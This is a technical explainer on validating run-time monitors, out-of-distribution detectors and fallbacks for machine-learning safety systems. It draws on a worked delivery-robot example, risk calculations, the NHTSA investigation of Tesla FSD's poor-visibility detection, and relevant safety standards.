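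To answer such questions, the device can try the rejected option in a small, random share of cases, under conditions where a failure does no harm. For example, the robot could drive slowly enough that a late result is harmless. If it tries medium speed in 5% of the rejected cases, each trial represents 20 cases. Of 100,000 images, it would reject medium speed for 10,000 and try it on 500 of those. About 200 misses in these trials would represent 4,000 misses across all rejected cases. Adding the 2,700 observed misses gives the correct total of 6,700, or 6.7%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points.

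The weighting works only if every kind of rejected case has some chance of being tried. If the robot runs trials only in empty corridors, those trials provide no data about crowds. The developers would have to recreate the most dangerous cases on a test track.

Companies face similar limits. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking and online retail. Two teams did not act on a small share of their predictions, so they could see what happened without an intervention. Regulation or business risk prevented two others from doing this.

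Randomised trials don't always make it faster to detect that a model has got worse. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated doctors arranging extra appointments for patients whom a model rated at high risk of returning to hospital. Randomising the appointments helped when the model got worse for patients who had one, but delayed detection when it got worse for those who had none. Ordinary monitoring, which ignored the effect of the appointments, was the fastest method in some settings and among the slowest in others. Among the methods that corrected for this effect, checking for overconfidence within groups detected problems most reliably.

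A device can also set its bounds from trials alone. In Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, a classifier either gives a set of possible answers or asks for the correct one, but never both. Over T rounds it asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them, and its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a chosen level and m is the number of thresholds it can choose from.

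Skalse and colleagues tested this on a program that sorts requests to a language model into 14 safety categories. The method looked up the correct category about 5% of the time, and its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used the correct category every time. The guarantee was weak, allowing coverage 23 percentage points below β with 8,584 requests and 32 thresholds. With a million requests, the allowed gap would be 4.7 points. The guarantee also assumes that the device's actions don't change the later data, which is doubtful for a robot whose clock speed affects its chip's temperature.

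### When recalibration needs a fresh test

Developers always need to test a new margin on cases they didn't use to set it. If they set the margin at the 190th smallest of 199 errors, at least 190 of those 199 runs fall within it by construction, so testing on the same runs can't show whether the margin holds on new ones. They also need new cases when a model fails and they widen its intervals until it passes, as Valentin suggests.

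Passing a test is weaker evidence if developers have made several attempts, even with fresh data each time. A bound with 93% coverage passes the 1,000-case test about 18% of the time, so if developers try ten such versions on separate data, the probability that at least one passes is 86%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass. Developers should count every attempt and have no access to the final test data until they have finalized the design.

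How much they have to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New margin, same model and conditions | Coverage and width on unused recordings |
| New model, compiler or chip | Calibration and all group tests |
| New building or season | Coverage on recordings from there |
| New alarm threshold | Coverage on the cases that the monitor now accepts |

Earlier results can sometimes reduce this work. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which a past randomised trial can put bounds on the effect of an updated model that wasn't in the trial. Suppose a new margin changes the robot's clock speed for 600 of 10,000 recorded images. The robot would do the same as before for the other 9,400, where 94 results were late. If the change doesn't affect the chip's temperature or anything else in those 9,400 runs, between 94 and 694 results (0.9%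 to 6.9%) would be late with the new margin. That range is too wide to approve the margin under a 5% limit, but the developers need new runs only for the 600 images where the clock speed changed.

If the device adjusts its own margin after every run, developers cannot test each new value separately. They can instead test the update rule by replaying whole trips in their original order, including quiet nights followed by sudden crowds. They would need to retest whenever they change the rule, its step size or the range of margins it may use.

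## What must be shown about the detector, the fallback and the whole system?

Developers have to show three things that a good detector score alone does not establish: that the detector catches dangerous inputs at the threshold the device will use, that the fallback then finishes in time, and that the complete device causes less harm with the detector and fallback than without them.

### Why a high AUROC is weak evidence

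AUROC, the ranking score used earlier to compare detectors, equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A device runs at one threshold, which fixes its false-alarm rate, so most of the average comes from settings that nobody would use.

Two hypothetical detectors for the robot both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 90% of unfamiliar images above every familiar one but can't distinguish the other 10% from familiar images. Detector B gives every unfamiliar image the same score, and 5% of familiar images score higher.

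| False-alarm rate | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

At ten images a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. The developers would want a lower rate, but B is useless at lower rates. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC, so a detector can reach 0.99 without detecting any out-of-distribution images in that range.

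The result also depends on which unfamiliar images the developers test. If the detector catches all of 900 outdoor scenes but only 30 of 100 glass walls, its overall detection rate is 93%. In an office building, where most unfamiliar images would show glass walls, the rate would be closer to 30%.

Unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data, called near-OOD, are harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues cite a method that detected them with over 90% accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. The robot's developers could supply the name "glass wall", but they cannot name an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

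### Tests drawn from the hazards

The developers should fix the threshold before the final test. They can then report false alarms per hour of ordinary driving and the detection rate for each hazard. The hazards come from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the device could hurt someone and what could lead to each. For the robot, the list might include glass walls, low sun, a dirty lens and an overheated chip.

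Some hazards start inside the device. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that begin to vibrate, and software modules that use different units for the same temperature, Celsius in one and Fahrenheit in another. Developers can inject such faults deliberately. If the robot's software misreads 90 °C as 90 °F, it records a chip temperature of 32 °C. This is within the familiar range of 30 to 75 °C, so the range check accepts an overheated chip. A camera that keeps sending the same corridor image would also pass, because the image is familiar. The robot needs to check the image's age to catch that fault.

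Fog, blur and heat need tests at several strengths. At each strength, the developers should record whether the main function failed and whether the alarm worked. Here are invented results for 100 obstacles at each level of fog:

| Fog | Obstacles overlooked | Overlooked without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 4 | 3 |
| Medium | 25 | 15 |
| Thick | 70 | 2 |

The robot is in the most danger in medium fog, which hides obstacles but often leaves the score below the threshold. A test with only clear air and thick fog would not have shown this.

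Artificial fog is easy to produce, but the detector may react to the way the software draws it. The developers should repeat some fog levels with real fog and check that the detector's scores agree. They should also test both sudden and gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a lighting failure in a warehouse and plants growing around a farm robot. A monitor that compares each image with the last few might detect the lighting failure but miss the plant growth.

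### From the alarm to a safe state

A full test starts when the dangerous condition appears and ends when the device is safe. For the robot, the developers would log when the glass comes into view, when the score crosses the threshold, when the brakes engage and when the wheels stop. If a run takes too long, they can use the log to find which step to fix.

These runs should use the robot's own hardware, with the chip hot and the usual competing programs running. The glass should appear at random moments in the monitor's cycle, so that some runs include late checks like those that caused the Duckiebot's collisions.

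Collisions should be too rare to count on the real robot, so the developers would estimate them in simulation, using the delays measured on the hardware. They should include a robot that never falls back and one that always does. In this invented comparison over 1,000 trips, the fallback is to drive slowly:

| System | Collisions | Trips completed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls back | 20 | 970 |
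| Falls back on a random 12% of trips | 18 | 902 |
| Falls back when the detector raises an alarm (12% of trips) | 6 | 900 |
| Always falls back | 5 | 400 |

Comparing the version that uses the detector with the random version shows what the detector contributes. Both complete about 900 trips, but the one with the detector has a third as many collisions. A better detector could prevent only about one more collision, because five remain even when the robot always drives slowly (last row). To get below five, the developers would have to improve the fallback.

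### Estimating the remaining risk

Suppose the robot meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours, the monitor misses 5% of them, and a miss injures someone 10% of the time. The risk from misses is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005 injuries per hour,

or 5 in 100,000 hours. A hundred robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would injure about 20 people a year.

This leaves out the events that the monitor catches. If the fallback still ends in an injury 1% of the time, it adds

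0.01 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.000095 injuries per hour,

which is almost twice the risk from misses. The total is 14.5 in 100,000 hours. If the developers had set a limit of 10 in 100,000, the first calculation would pass and the complete one would fail. False stops add further risk if a forklift can run into a stationary robot.

Each factor is an estimate. A monitor that missed 5 of 100 independent test events has a measured miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10%, which would double the risk from misses. The frequency of dangerous events is often harder to measure, because the robot may not log the events it fails to detect.

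### When the detector and the predictor fail together

The 5% miss rate in this calculation has to apply to the events in which the obstacle detector fails. Developers often measure it on all unfamiliar inputs instead, including those that the obstacle detector handles well. The two rates can differ greatly. In both columns below, the monitor misses 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar events and the robot overlooks an obstacle in 100:

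| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle overlooked, no alarm | 5 | 40 |
| Obstacle overlooked, alarm | 95 | 60 |
| Obstacle found, no alarm | 45 | 10 |
| Obstacle found, alarm | 855 | 890 |

The monitor misses 5 of the 100 dangerous events if failures are independent, but 40 if there is a shared weakness. The risk from misses then rises from 5 to 40 per 100,000 hours. Reporting only the 5% overall miss rate would hide this increase.

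Engineers have long had the same problem with duplicated hardware. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, suggests estimating a "beta factor", the share of failures that disable both channels at once. A similar calculation works for the robot. If 10% of the obstacle detector's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, and the monitor misses 5% of the rest, the monitor's overall miss rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, nearly triple the 5% it would be with no shared causes.

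Components that share training data can fail on the same events, just as components that share a sensor can. If no training image showed glass, two separately trained networks may both classify it as open space. A second sensor of a different kind helps more than a second network on the same images, but the developers still have to test both components on the same events and count how often both fail.

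### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a detector of this kind in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD can steer and brake, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

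NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed so far, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

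Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system failed to detect the problem or warned too late, and FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This pattern is consistent with a shared weakness. FSD relies only on cameras, so glare that hides a car could also hide the evidence that something is wrong. NHTSA does not establish that cause, however, and a miss rate can't be calculated from the crashes because they exclude cases where a driver braked in time after an alert.

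Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. These limits would also make the frequency of dangerous events hard to estimate.

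The case is now an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall demand. NHTSA (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754. The agency will assess whether the system warns drivers early enough to respond. It was also looking into six more crashes that might be related, according to a Reuters report relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

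In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several ask for the kinds of evidence that the robot's developers would need:

- the alarm threshold of two versions of the detector, with counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
- the times from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, the alert and the handover to the driver
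- the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- any conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise

NHTSA also asks whether the changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility affected the number of misses. An effect is likely if Tesla made the changes by raising a threshold.

The fallback is a person, so the alert needs testing too. A detector could catch every case of glare and still fail to prevent a crash if the driver doesn't notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond.

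Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and false braking. The detector's error counts were still due on 12 August. NHTSA has not published a conclusion, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

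### What standards and law ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when the sun blinds a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI could fit into safety systems of the kind IEC 61508 covers. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) guides developers through a safety argument for a learned component. Of the texts in the table, only Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law.

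| Text | What it asks for | Binding? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Identify conditions that trigger hazards, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor vehicles after release | No | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI, argue that it meets them, and plan safety measures for operation | No | Which uncertainty method to use, and with what coverage |
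| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | The standard asks for detection of dangerous faults and a safe response; the report describes supervising AI and switching to a backup | No; the report contains no requirements | How to assign a failure rate to a learned detector |
| EASA concept paper | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and outputs within performance limits | No | Systems that keep learning in service |
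| AMLAS | Monitor the assumptions behind the safety argument and record wrong outputs | No | Alarm thresholds and acceptable miss rates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and resilience to errors and faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans | Yes, for high-risk systems | Whether to use calibrated intervals or OOD detection |

A voluntary standard can still matter because customers and approval authorities may ask for it. EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

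The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Cars and aircraft have separate approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

IEC 61508 gives the most specific numbers. For a safety function that a system needs more than once a year, its lowest level, SIL 1, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The robot needs its monitor about once in 100 hours, so with a 5% miss rate the monitor would miss about 50 events in that time. The same miss rate would meet SIL 1 if the robot needed the monitor no more than once a year, because the limit is then failure in up to 10% of cases. The comparison gives only a sense of scale,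 because these limits apply to random hardware failures. A network that fails to detect glass has a fault closer to a design flaw, which the standard addresses through rules for development and testing.

Developers therefore have to choose and defend most of the numbers themselves. A company could follow the process in any of the voluntary texts and still pick a threshold at which the detector misses medium fog.

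### A short safety argument

Developers make that defence in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. The developers start with a requirement for the whole system and derive each component's requirements from it. Independent testers should then check the learned model before release.

Suppose the robot's top claim is that it injures people at most 10 times in 100,000 hours through unfamiliar situations. The earlier estimate was 14.5, so the developers improve the fallback until it ends in an injury in at most 0.5% of alarms. The risk falls to 5 + 4.75 = 9.75 in 100,000 hours, and the argument needs these supporting claims:

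| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous unfamiliar events occur at most once in 100 hours | Reviewed recordings from the buildings where the robot will work | More frequent events in service |
| The monitor misses at most 5% of them | Hazard tests that record the monitor and the obstacle detector together | A cluster of misses, or a new condition that blinds both |
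| At most 10% of misses injure someone | Speed limits, impact tests and records of how close people walk | Higher speeds or busier corridors |
| At most 0.5% of alarms end in an injury | Full runs on the robot's hardware, with heat and competing programs | Longer stopping distances, for example from worn brakes |

Coverage tests of the run-time bound also support the last claim, although a guaranteed stopping distance still needs a worst-case time.

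The last claim takes many test runs to support. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of alarms end in an injury, the developers need 598 independent test runs without an injury. They can run the tests safely with dummies and count any contact as an injury, which makes the test somewhat stricter than necessary.

The total of 9.75 leaves almost no room for error, so a small change in any factor can invalidate the argument. If dangerous events are twice as common as assumed, the estimate doubles to 19.5 and the top claim fails, even if the monitor and the brakes work as they did in the tests. The developers would then have to restrict where the robot drives, or slow it down, until they can support the claim again. Hodge and colleagues want the device to log violations of its requirements during operation, and they expect lasting changes in the environment to require updates to the model,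 the detector and the safety case.
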